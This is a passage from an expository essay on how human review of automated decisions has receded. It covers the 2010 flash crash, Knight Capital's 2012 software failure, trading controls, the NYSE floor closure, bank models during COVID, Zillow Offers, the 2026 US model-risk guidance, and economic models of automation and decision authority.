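The savings would also be smaller this time. Removing the flight engineer saved a salary on every flight of the affected aircraft, while single-pilot cruise would save one only on long flights, and only if duty limits changed. Manufacturers would have to pay for new monitoring systems and airlines for new training.

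EASA's plan to test the new systems with two pilots on board could provide some of the missing evidence, such as whether a monitor detects a drowsy pilot as quickly as a colleague does. It would not show how well people fly after two hours alone in a cockpit. Regulators can learn that from simulators or from letting some crews try it.

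## Trading and pricing outrun human review, 2005–2026

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot usually has at least a few seconds to work out what is wrong, but a trading computer can send thousands of orders in that time. In 2005 the SEC adopted rules that stop a US stock market from ignoring a better price displayed elsewhere, but only if a computer can trade at that price immediately. Prices that had to wait for a specialist on the NYSE floor lost that protection, and the exchange automated most of its trading over the next few years. Its average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009, according to the SEC.

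Nobody can check each order at that speed, so people now check before and after the trade. They decide in advance how much a computer may trade and at what prices, and software enforces those limits. If prices move too far anyway, software halts trading, and people work out what happened and which trades should stand.

### Why checking single trades doesn't pay

The basic review rule rarely justifies having a person check a single trade. Suppose a firm expects to earn $1 on a trade, but the price will be gone by the time a person has checked the trade. A review then loses the firm that $1 and uses the person's time. If one trade in 100,000 goes wrong and loses $1,000, the expected loss is one cent per trade, so the computer should trade alone.

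This calculation assumes that errors are independent. But software that sends one wrong order will often repeat the mistake, and can do so thousands of times before anyone reacts. All those trades depend on the same program and settings, so a person can check the program and settings instead of each trade. One check of a new program covers every trade it will make, so it can justify hours of work even when no single trade is worth reviewing.

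### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-mini, the most actively traded S&P 500 future, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Then a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell E-minis to protect the value of stocks it owned.

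| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the E-mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
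| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most stocks are back at normal prices |

The fund company could choose how much human judgment to use. In an earlier sale at least as large, it had combined manual trading with programs that considered price, time and volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it set one program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

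At 9% of trading volume, the program sells 1,800 contracts a minute if the market trades 20,000, and 5,400 if it trades 60,000. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within moments) passing the same contracts back and forth. The program therefore sold faster as real buyers became scarcer. Portfolio insurance had created a similar loop in 1987, but it sold in response to falling prices instead of rising volume.

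#### The five-second pause

The exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini at 2:45:28 without anyone at the exchange deciding to. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the software pauses a market when automatic sell orders are about to trigger one another and push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points (a little over 0.5%) in either direction. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day.

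Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why prices are falling, but it was long enough for selling pressure to ease and new buy orders to arrive, probably mostly from computers. Prices began to recover almost immediately, which suggests the pause helped, although buyers might have returned anyway once prices were low enough. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that advised the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

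#### People take over, and many stocks keep falling

While the E-mini recovered, many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves so that people could assess the market. Those people had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not heard about yet.

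Many firms stopped trading altogether. CFTC and SEC staff found that some switched to trading by hand but had to limit themselves to a few of their usual stocks, because their staff could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume.

With so few firms still buying, some orders to sell at any price went through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny that market makers post only because they must quote something. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, though more than 98% of all shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

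Each firm had a good reason to pause its own computers, but a firm that pauses alone stops buying while others' sell orders keep arriving. The E-mini pause stopped buyers and sellers together, so no one could trade at an absurd price while it lasted.

#### Did the large sale cause the crash?

The fund company's sale, which is central to the regulators' account, was only 1.49% of average daily volume, according to Kyle and Obizhaeva's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023). They use a formula, fitted to about 400,000 orders in individual US stocks, that predicts much larger price effects from large sales than conventional estimates do. Even so, it predicts a fall of only 0.61%, while the actual fall was 5.12%. They suggest that the speed of the sale may have magnified its effect.

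Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer the main alternative explanation in the academic literature. Arbitrage normally links markets, so a seller in one can reach buyers in all the others. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that these links broke before the crash, so the fund company could reach only the buyers in the E-mini market.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes the company as a victim. It sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, which he estimates cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. He adds that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

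The two accounts disagree about timing. Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were still buying E-minis and selling stocks as the E-mini approached its low at 2:45, so in the regulators' account the links carried the selling from one market to the other. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Even if they are right, the company had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and those sales may have helped to break the links. In 2015 US prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. His part in the crash remains disputed.

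The high-frequency traders seem to have behaved much as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues compared May 6 with the previous three days and found that the relationship between these traders' buying and price changes stayed the same during the crash. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Testing their programs on an ordinary day would not have revealed this problem, because the programs worked as intended.

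### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed stocks, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a faulty software update. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers that sent orders to the market. In 2005 Knight moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
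2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of eight servers, and no one checked the work.
3. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders on the eighth server activated Power Peg. It kept sending orders to the market because nothing told it that it had already bought or sold enough.
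5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers. That activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the system, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

The trades came at an average of about 1,500 a second. If a person needed two seconds to check each one, Knight would have needed about 3,000 people to keep up. But the SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event.

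When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked that limit to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when volume was high. The staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the orders almost at once. A real limit might have to be looser to allow for ordinary trading, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders within a minute and a half. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $14 million.

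Ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticized Knight for changing only what would prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

### Controls before and after the trade

Three kinds of control now do much of the work that a person checking each trade would once have done.

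| Control | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before the trade | Blocks orders that are too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated, or that exceed a credit or capital limit | Where to set the limits, and whether they are good enough |
| Price bands | Prevent trades too far from a stock's recent price, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge | How wide the bands are and, during a pause, what the stock is worth |
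| Cancellation after the trade | Records the trades and prices | Whether a trade was clearly an error |

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which made pre-trade limits compulsory for brokers with direct access to a market, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. A broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

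The rule already applied to Knight, and its staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the order router failed. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" in place. Moving human review to an earlier stage helps only if reviewers look for missing controls.

The first controls on single stocks came within weeks of the flash crash. The exchanges proposed pausing trading in certain stocks whose price moved 10% or more in five minutes, Compliance Week reported. Such a pause starts only after someone has traded at the bad price. From 2013 the exchanges replaced these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades at such prices. For the largest stocks, the band is usually 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40,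 nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes, long enough for people to look for news.

Canceling trades reverses errors only after they happen. On the evening of May 6, 2010, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. Someone who had sold at 59% below that price got nothing back. Traders who had bought stocks while prices were falling could not know which of their purchases would stand, and CFTC and SEC staff list this worry among the reasons firms gave for being cautious that afternoon. The exchanges later adopted fixed thresholds, which make the outcome easier to predict but leave less room for judgment.

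Since January 2018, the European Union has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have people monitor their orders in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Knight's staff had neither such alerts nor a way to cancel everything at once.

### The NYSE closes its floor, March 2020

Some people still traded on the NYSE floor in 2020. On March 18, after several people at the exchange tested positive for COVID-19, its parent company announced that it would close the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). From March 23 the exchange ran entirely by computer.

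*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used the closure as a natural experiment. It compared the change in NYSE stocks with the change in a control group that the closure did not affect. Markets were in turmoil that month, so looking only at NYSE stocks before and after the closure would have mixed up its effect with the effect of the pandemic. If trading costs rose by 10% for NYSE stocks and 7% for the control group, for example, the study would attribute the extra 3 percentage points to the closure.

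They found that spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices) widened for NYSE stocks relative to the control group. Pricing errors, or temporary departures from the price that available information would justify, also grew. University at Buffalo (2023) put that increase at 2–6%. Roesch gave two explanations there: people on the floor pass on information that electronic trading doesn't carry, and clients can give a floor broker some freedom to decide how to trade for them.

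The comparison would exaggerate the floor's value if the pandemic hit the NYSE's companies harder than those in the control group. Brogaard and colleagues also studied two partial reopenings in calmer conditions, which makes it less likely that this explains the result. But the effect is small, and the exchange kept working without anyone on the floor. Because floor traders did not spend their time checking computers' decisions, the study is better evidence that people add information to a market than that they catch machines' errors.

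The NYSE, which had a financial interest in the question, released its own study in May 2020 crediting floor traders with saving investors millions of dollars a day. Yet Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported that the closure had not significantly reduced the exchange's market share. Investors may have paid slightly more for their trades, but few seem to have moved their trading elsewhere as a result.

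### Bank models in the pandemic

The pandemic also changed the conditions for which banks had built their models, because the recent data used to train them included no sudden shutdown of much of the economy. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks about machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data. About 35% of the banks reported that the pandemic had made their models perform worse, according to Finextra.

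Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, found that the number of applications banks used had stayed the same or increased during the pandemic. Half of the banks expected the technology to become more important as a result of the pandemic. These findings do not suggest a general retreat to human judgment. However, the survey did not measure how many more errors the models made, and a bank can keep a model running while its staff check more of the results.

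The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* recommended monitoring and validating models more continuously instead of relying on static tests. This can detect a change sooner, but often still after a delay. A lender quickly learns that its applicants have changed, but it may need months to learn how many will fail to repay.

### Zillow's home-buying business

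Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. Zillow forecast what a home would sell for, bought the home, repaired it and tried to resell it. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

Then the housing market slowed. Fortune (2021) reported that sales of homes priced below $250,000 matched the previous year's in May but were down 23% by September. Zillow expected to sell many of its homes for less than it had paid. It reduced the homes' stated value by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it had bought that quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. In November it announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff.

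Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices were far less predictable than the company had anticipated. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the difficulty was in forecasting prices six months or more ahead. Two weeks earlier, Zillow had paused its purchases and blamed a shortage of workers to repair the homes. Both explanations may be true, because slow repairs delay a sale and so require a longer forecast.

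Zillow had time for human review, since an offer on a house can easily wait a day. But it could discover a bad price only when it tried to resell the home, and by then it had bought thousands more at similar prices. A person checking each offer against recent sales nearby might have approved most of them, because those sales also predated the slowdown. A limit on how many unsold homes the company could hold would have limited its exposure without requiring a forecast, as a limit on total positions could have done for Knight.

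### What US regulators ask for in 2026

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on banks' models was a 2011 document that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. It asked banks to subject each model to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by qualified people who were independent enough to object. They reviewed the model's design, data and results, but the guidance did not require anyone to approve each of the model's decisions.

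On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance is looser. It sets out principles, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and is not enforceable in itself, as Leung (2026) explains in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*. Banks now have to decide which of their models are risky enough to need close review and how often to test them. This follows the basic review rule that a model that can do little harm deserves less checking. But it relies on banks to recognize which models are dangerous, and Knight's staff failed to recognize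 the danger in the system that sent its orders.

The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a statistical model that predicts default, but not an AI agent that reads an application and decides what to do with it. Leung reports that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on AI separately, which would not itself tell banks what to do.

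Other rules apply whatever kind of software a firm uses. A US lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give the specific reasons, even if a machine made the decision. An AI agent that trades through a broker faces the same limits under Rule 15c3-5 as any other trader. Those limits would stop an agent from sending a million orders by mistake, but not from making poor investments of ordinary size. They also apply to one broker at a time, so they would not stop agents at many firms from selling together, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. The market would then depend on price bands and trading halts, as it would if people had placed the orders.

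## Economists model who does what and who decides, 2016–2025

Machines, wages, laws and habits were all changing together when airlines removed the flight engineer and exchanges automated their floors, so the history can't show how much each of them mattered. In a model, an economist can hold most things fixed and work out what follows when one of them changes. Four models from these years bear on the review boundary. They deal with which tasks machines take over, how much a person adds to a decision made with a machine's help, who should have the final say, and who handles the cases that others can't solve. None describes review exactly, so it matters what each one leaves out.

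### Which tasks machines take over

In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) set out to explain why two centuries of automation have not left people without work. They circulated a first version in 2016, and the *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2018.

In their model, production requires a range of tasks numbered from *N* − 1 to *N* in order of complexity. People can do all of them, and machines can do those up to *I*. A machine is equally productive at every task it can do, while people are more productive at the more complex tasks. Leaving out some inputs that both methods need, task *i* costs *W*/γ(*i*) with labor and *R* with a machine, where *W* is the wage, γ(*i*) is a worker's productivity at task *i* and *R* is the cost of renting a machine.

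A firm therefore automates a task only if a machine can do it (*i* ≤ *I*) and costs no more than a worker (*R* ≤ *W*/γ(*i*)). The two costs are equal at the task Ĩ where γ(Ĩ) = *W*/*R*. Machines do every task up to *I* or Ĩ, whichever is lower.

For example, let tasks run from 0 to 1, let γ(*i*) = 1 + *i*, and let a machine cost 1.

| Wage | Machines can do tasks up to | Machines are cheaper up to | Machines do tasks up to |
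|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first row, better technology would lead to more automation. In the second, it would change nothing, because firms already have machines they don't find worth using. In the third, some tasks have gone back to people because wages are lower.

#### Why automation slows itself

People also invent new, more complex tasks, which replace the simplest ones and raise *N*. In 2000, about 70% of US software developers had new job titles. Acemoglu and Restrepo associate about 60% of the roughly 50 million jobs that the United States added between 1980 and 2015 with faster growth in occupations that had many new titles. This is a correlation, and growing occupations may acquire more titles because they are growing, but it suggests that new tasks account for much of the job growth.

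A fixed number of scientists either automate old tasks or create new ones, whichever is more profitable. The profit from automating a task depends on how much cheaper a machine is than a worker. At a wage of 1.5 in the example, automating task 0.1 saves 0.36 per unit (1.5/1.1 − 1), but automating task 0.4 saves only 0.07. Each step of automation leaves people with tasks they do more productively, so automating the next task saves less and some scientists switch to creating new tasks.

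Wages complicate this. In the long run, automation makes the economy more productive and raises wages, which makes new tasks less profitable too. The balance is stable only if automation loses more of its value than new tasks do. Whether that happens depends on the cost of capital and on how good scientists are at each kind of work:

| Cost of machines in the long run | Scientists' productivity at automation, relative to creating tasks | Long-run outcome |
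|---|---|---|
| Very low compared with wages | Any | Machines can end up doing everything |
| Higher | High | One stable mix of people and machines |
| Higher | Intermediate | Several possible mixes |
| Higher | Low | People do everything |

The stable mix requires scientists to be good at automation, because otherwise nobody would automate and there would be no mix.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the outcome in which machines do everything to the fate of horses, an analogy they take from the economist Wassily Leontief. When machines are cheap enough, creating a task for people is no longer profitable.

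The effect of a surge in automation on labor's share of income also depends on what caused the surge. If the cause is a chance run of inventions, the share falls and then returns to its old level. If automation becomes permanently easier, the share settles at a lower level, and a large enough change in the economy can lead to full automation.

The stable mix also depends on the assumption that patents require an inventor to compensate the owner of the technology the invention replaces. Without compensation, inventors care about the whole revenue from a task and not just the saving, so a stable mix is possible only if automation gets harder as it approaches the most complex tasks. Otherwise the economy drifts toward all machines or all people. The model also assumes a fixed supply of human scientists, so it doesn't cover what happens when machines do the research.

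#### From producing to reviewing

The two limits on automation also apply to review. An organization stops reviewing a kind of decision only if the machine is able and legally allowed to make it, and only if a review costs more than it saves. Changing one limit has no effect while the other still keeps the review in place. For instance, when the UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, an employer whose reviews still saved more than they cost had no reason to stop them.

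The brake works less well because a single organization can't lower reviewers' pay much by reviewing fewer cases. A whole industry would have to cut back, and the effect may take years. If automation did lower reviewers' pay, so that a review cost $40 instead of $50, the organization in the earlier worked example (with *a* = 0.1) would move its boundary from 0.5 to 0.4 and review 60% of cases instead of half.

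Other parts don't carry over. The purpose of review is to catch mistakes, and machines in this model never make any. Review resembles a new task when the machine first arrives, but it exists only because a machine is doing the work and shrinks as the machine improves, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks stay with people until someone automates them. The model also keeps γ(*i*) fixed, so people are as good at a task after years of not doing it as they were before (other models let skill change with practice). Nothing in the model represents decision authority or accountability.

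### How much a person adds

A person may have decision authority over every case and still have little effect on the outcomes. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers rather than economists, proposed a way to measure this effect in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They use "responsibility" to mean causal influence on the outcome, not the duty to answer for it. They were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons, where governments had promised to keep a human "in the loop" without saying how much that human had to contribute.

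Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an action *Z* can take several values with probabilities *p*, its entropy is *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If *Y* stands for everything the machine has observed, concluded and recommended, then *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once we know *Y*. The person's responsibility is the share that remains:

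Responsibility = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

If the machine's output settles what happens, the share is 0. If the machine's output tells us nothing about what happens, it is 1.

Suppose a bank's software recommends approving half of all applications and rejecting the rest, and a loan officer makes the final decision. Suppose also that the officer follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. Before we see the recommendation, the uncertainty about the final decision, *H*(*Z*), is 1 bit. Afterward, it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the officer's responsibility is 47%.

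| How often the officer follows the software | Officer's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The measure quantifies the ICO's worry about recruiters who just pass on a machine's rankings. But it measures independence from the machine, not usefulness. An officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin gets 100%, and one who always does the opposite of what it recommends gets 0%. A careful reviewer who overrules an excellent machine once in 1,000 cases gets about 1%, even if each correction prevents a million-dollar loss. A low score is a reason to ask what purpose the reviewer serves, but it doesn't show that the review is worthless.

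#### What the measure predicts

To predict responsibility, Douer and Meyer describe the person and the machine by their *sensitivity*, or how well each can tell two kinds of case apart. The two kinds produce overlapping ranges of evidence, and sensitivity is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a detector classifies 69% of cases correctly at a sensitivity of 1 and 87% at 2.3.

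They assume that the person is rational, knows how good the machine is and has some evidence that the machine lacks. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's responsibility should be below 20%, and if it is three times as sensitive, the person's responsibility should be almost zero. If the two are equally good, the person's responsibility should be 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine's opinion helps little, even when the person is a poor judge too.

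When a machine's designers and its user disagree about goals, the user should rely on the machine less, even if it is much better at telling cases apart. For example, the designers might set it to raise an alarm far more readily than the user would.

The measure also gives the same result whether a person must approve each action or can only stop it (levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale), as long as the person has time to decide. In practice people are often short of time, and doing nothing is easier than acting, so this result probably makes the second arrangement look better than it is.

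#### What people did in the experiments

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. The students acted as quality inspectors, judging in each trial whether an item was intact or defective from the height of a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller and made up 40% of the total. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of the item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

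In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a poor machine and a good one. The researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap between the two kinds of rectangle. In the second experiment, all 30 students had the harder task and two good machines. One machine used a threshold that suited the students' payoffs, while the other raised the alarm so readily that it flagged 65% of intact items.

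| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Machine's threshold | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Suits the student | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Suits the student | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | Suits the student | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | Suits the student | 47% | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Suits the student (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Too many alarms | 73% | 85% |

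Predictions and results have a correlation of 0.98 across the six rows, but a high correlation only requires the averages to rise and fall together. The predictions for the second and fifth rows are far off. When a good machine was helping them, students who were poor at the task kept nearly four times as much influence over the decision as they should have.

This made them less accurate. In the first experiment, the weaker students working with the good machine reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the machine alone had 2.3. At a neutral threshold, that means being right about 84% of the time instead of 87%, so the students would have done better to copy the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated themselves, and note that earlier experiments had found the same thing.

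An organization that wants "meaningful" human involvement could easily reward this mistake, because the measured scores of 46% and 43% look much better than the predicted 12%, even though the extra influence made the decisions worse.

The experiments were short and the stakes were small. Students had 100 trials with each machine, got feedback after every one, and knew that machine errors were common. A reviewer who sees one error a month, and may never learn of the ones that got through, could easily make the opposite mistake and trust the machine too much. The model also assumes that both abilities and the pattern of cases stay fixed, so anyone using it would have to measure everything again after the context changed.

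### Who should have the final say

In Douer and Meyer's model, the person always makes the final decision. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) let the employer give decision authority to either a person or an AI, and examine how that choice affects the person's effort. In one of their examples, a long-haul truck driver knows how to handle odd road layouts near construction sites, but might also take a detour for lunch in a friend's town.

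The model has a set of possible projects (or routes, or job candidates), and at first nobody knows which is which.

| Choice | Employer's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's favorite | *B* | β*b* |
| The person's favorite | α*B* | *b* |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | A large loss | A large loss |

α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. At α = 0.9, the employer loses only a tenth of the value when the decision follows the person's preference.

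The employer assigns authority to the person or the AI, and the person then chooses an effort level *e*. Effort reduces the person's payoff by *g*(*e*) and gives them a probability *e* of learning each project's payoffs. The AI learns them with probability *E*, without reducing anyone's payoff. Whoever lacks authority reports what they know to whoever has it, who then chooses a project. If the person has authority and learns the payoffs, they pick their favorite project. Otherwise they accept the AI's suggestion, if there is one. If the AI has authority, the roles are reversed.

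| | Person has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's expected payoff | *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* |
| Person's expected payoff | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*) | *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*) |
| Person's effort satisfies | *g*′(*e*) = (1 − β*E*)*b* | *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b* |

The last row gives the level of effort beyond which more effort isn't worth it to the person. Effort is lower when the AI has authority, because the person's work then matters only if the AI fails. Whether the person or the AI has authority, effort falls as the AI gets better. Athey and colleagues warn that people may "fall asleep at the wheel". The study of Boeing 747 pilots, whose thoughts wandered more on autopilot than when they flew by hand, fits this pattern but didn't test the model.

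#### A better AI can leave the employer worse off

Let *B* = *b* = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and let effort cost *e*²/2, so that *g*′(*e*) = *e*. The person's effort is then 1 − 0.5*E* with human authority and 1 − *E* with AI authority. Putting these into the payoffs gives the employer:

- 0.9 − 0.45*E* + 0.5*E*² if the person has authority
- 0.9 − 0.8*E* + 0.9*E*² if the AI has authority
- 0.9 if there is no AI, since the person then makes full effort and always finds the answer

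| How often the AI finds the answer | Effort, person in charge | Effort, AI in charge | Employer's payoff, person in charge | Employer's payoff, AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| 87.5% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

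An AI that has authority and finds the answer half the time earns the employer 0.5. In the other half of cases, the person, who now makes only half the effort, finds the answer half as often as they would alone, which adds 0.225. The total of 0.725 is less than the 0.9 the person would have produced alone, because the AI replaces work that would have been done anyway and reduces the person's effort on the rest.

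Human authority is better than AI authority until the AI succeeds 87.5% of the time, but having no AI is better than both until the success rate reaches about 88.9% (eight-ninths). At that point, a slight improvement in the AI switches the best arrangement from no AI to an AI in charge, and the person's effort drops from 1 to 0.11.

Athey and colleagues print a simpler condition for this kind of effort cost, under which the AI should have authority whenever 1 ≥ αβ. That is always true, so the AI would have authority at every level of *E*, which contradicts the table. The error comes from a ratio of the two efforts, which they inverted. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the correct condition, that AI authority is better when 1 − 2α + αβ + (α − β)*E* is positive. With these numbers, the expression is −0.35 + 0.4*E*, which is positive when *E* is above 87.5%. If α were only 0.5, it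 would be positive at every *E*, because a person with such different interests isn't worth motivating.

#### How far the result depends on the numbers

Having no AI does well here because *b* is set to 1, which describes someone so motivated that they never fail when working alone. If *b* is 0.5, the person alone finds the answer half the time and earns the employer 0.45. Adding an AI that succeeds half the time raises this to 0.65 if the person keeps authority and to 0.61 if the AI gets it, and every improvement in the AI now helps. The employer should still hand authority to the AI when its success rate reaches exactly 87.5%, because changing *b* scales both efforts equally. The handover point is therefore less sensitive to *b* than the claim that a mediocre AI is worse than none, which holds only when the person would do very well alone.

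Athey and colleagues sort the possibilities into four types:

| | AI has authority | Person has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Employer wants the best AI available | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| Employer prefers a worse one | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

With *b* = 0.5, the employer should use augmentation AI up to 87.5% and replacement AI after that. The employer deliberately keeps an "unreliable" AI less capable than it could be, so that people stay alert. An "antagonistic" AI makes suggestions that the person dislikes, which gives them a reason to find a better answer first. An employer could also pay people for finding answers or test them from time to time, but the model leaves out such incentives to isolate the effect of authority.

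The jump in authority is not a tipping point in the sense used here, because if the AI gets worse again, the employer takes authority back and the person immediately works harder. That relies on everyone knowing *E* and adjusting at once. Suppose (still with *b* = 1) that an AI with authority succeeds 95% of the time, so the person's effort is 0.05, and that a context change then cuts its success rate to 80%. Once the person adjusts, the employer would do best to switch the AI off and earn 0.9. But while the person's effort is still 0.05, switching it off earns 0.045 and leaving it on earns 0.81.

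A bigger gap in the model as a guide to review is that its AI never recommends a disastrous project by mistake. The AI either finds the right answer or detects that it hasn't, so the person's effort goes into a separate search rather than into checking the AI's answer. In one extension the AI sometimes picks a less suitable project, but never a disastrous one. If the AI could be confidently wrong, a lazy person would harm the employer more than the table shows, and the employer should wait longer before giving up human authority.

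### Who handles the exceptions

The employer in that model has one person and one AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models a whole economy in which people sort themselves into jobs. It appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* after drafts from 2023 onward.

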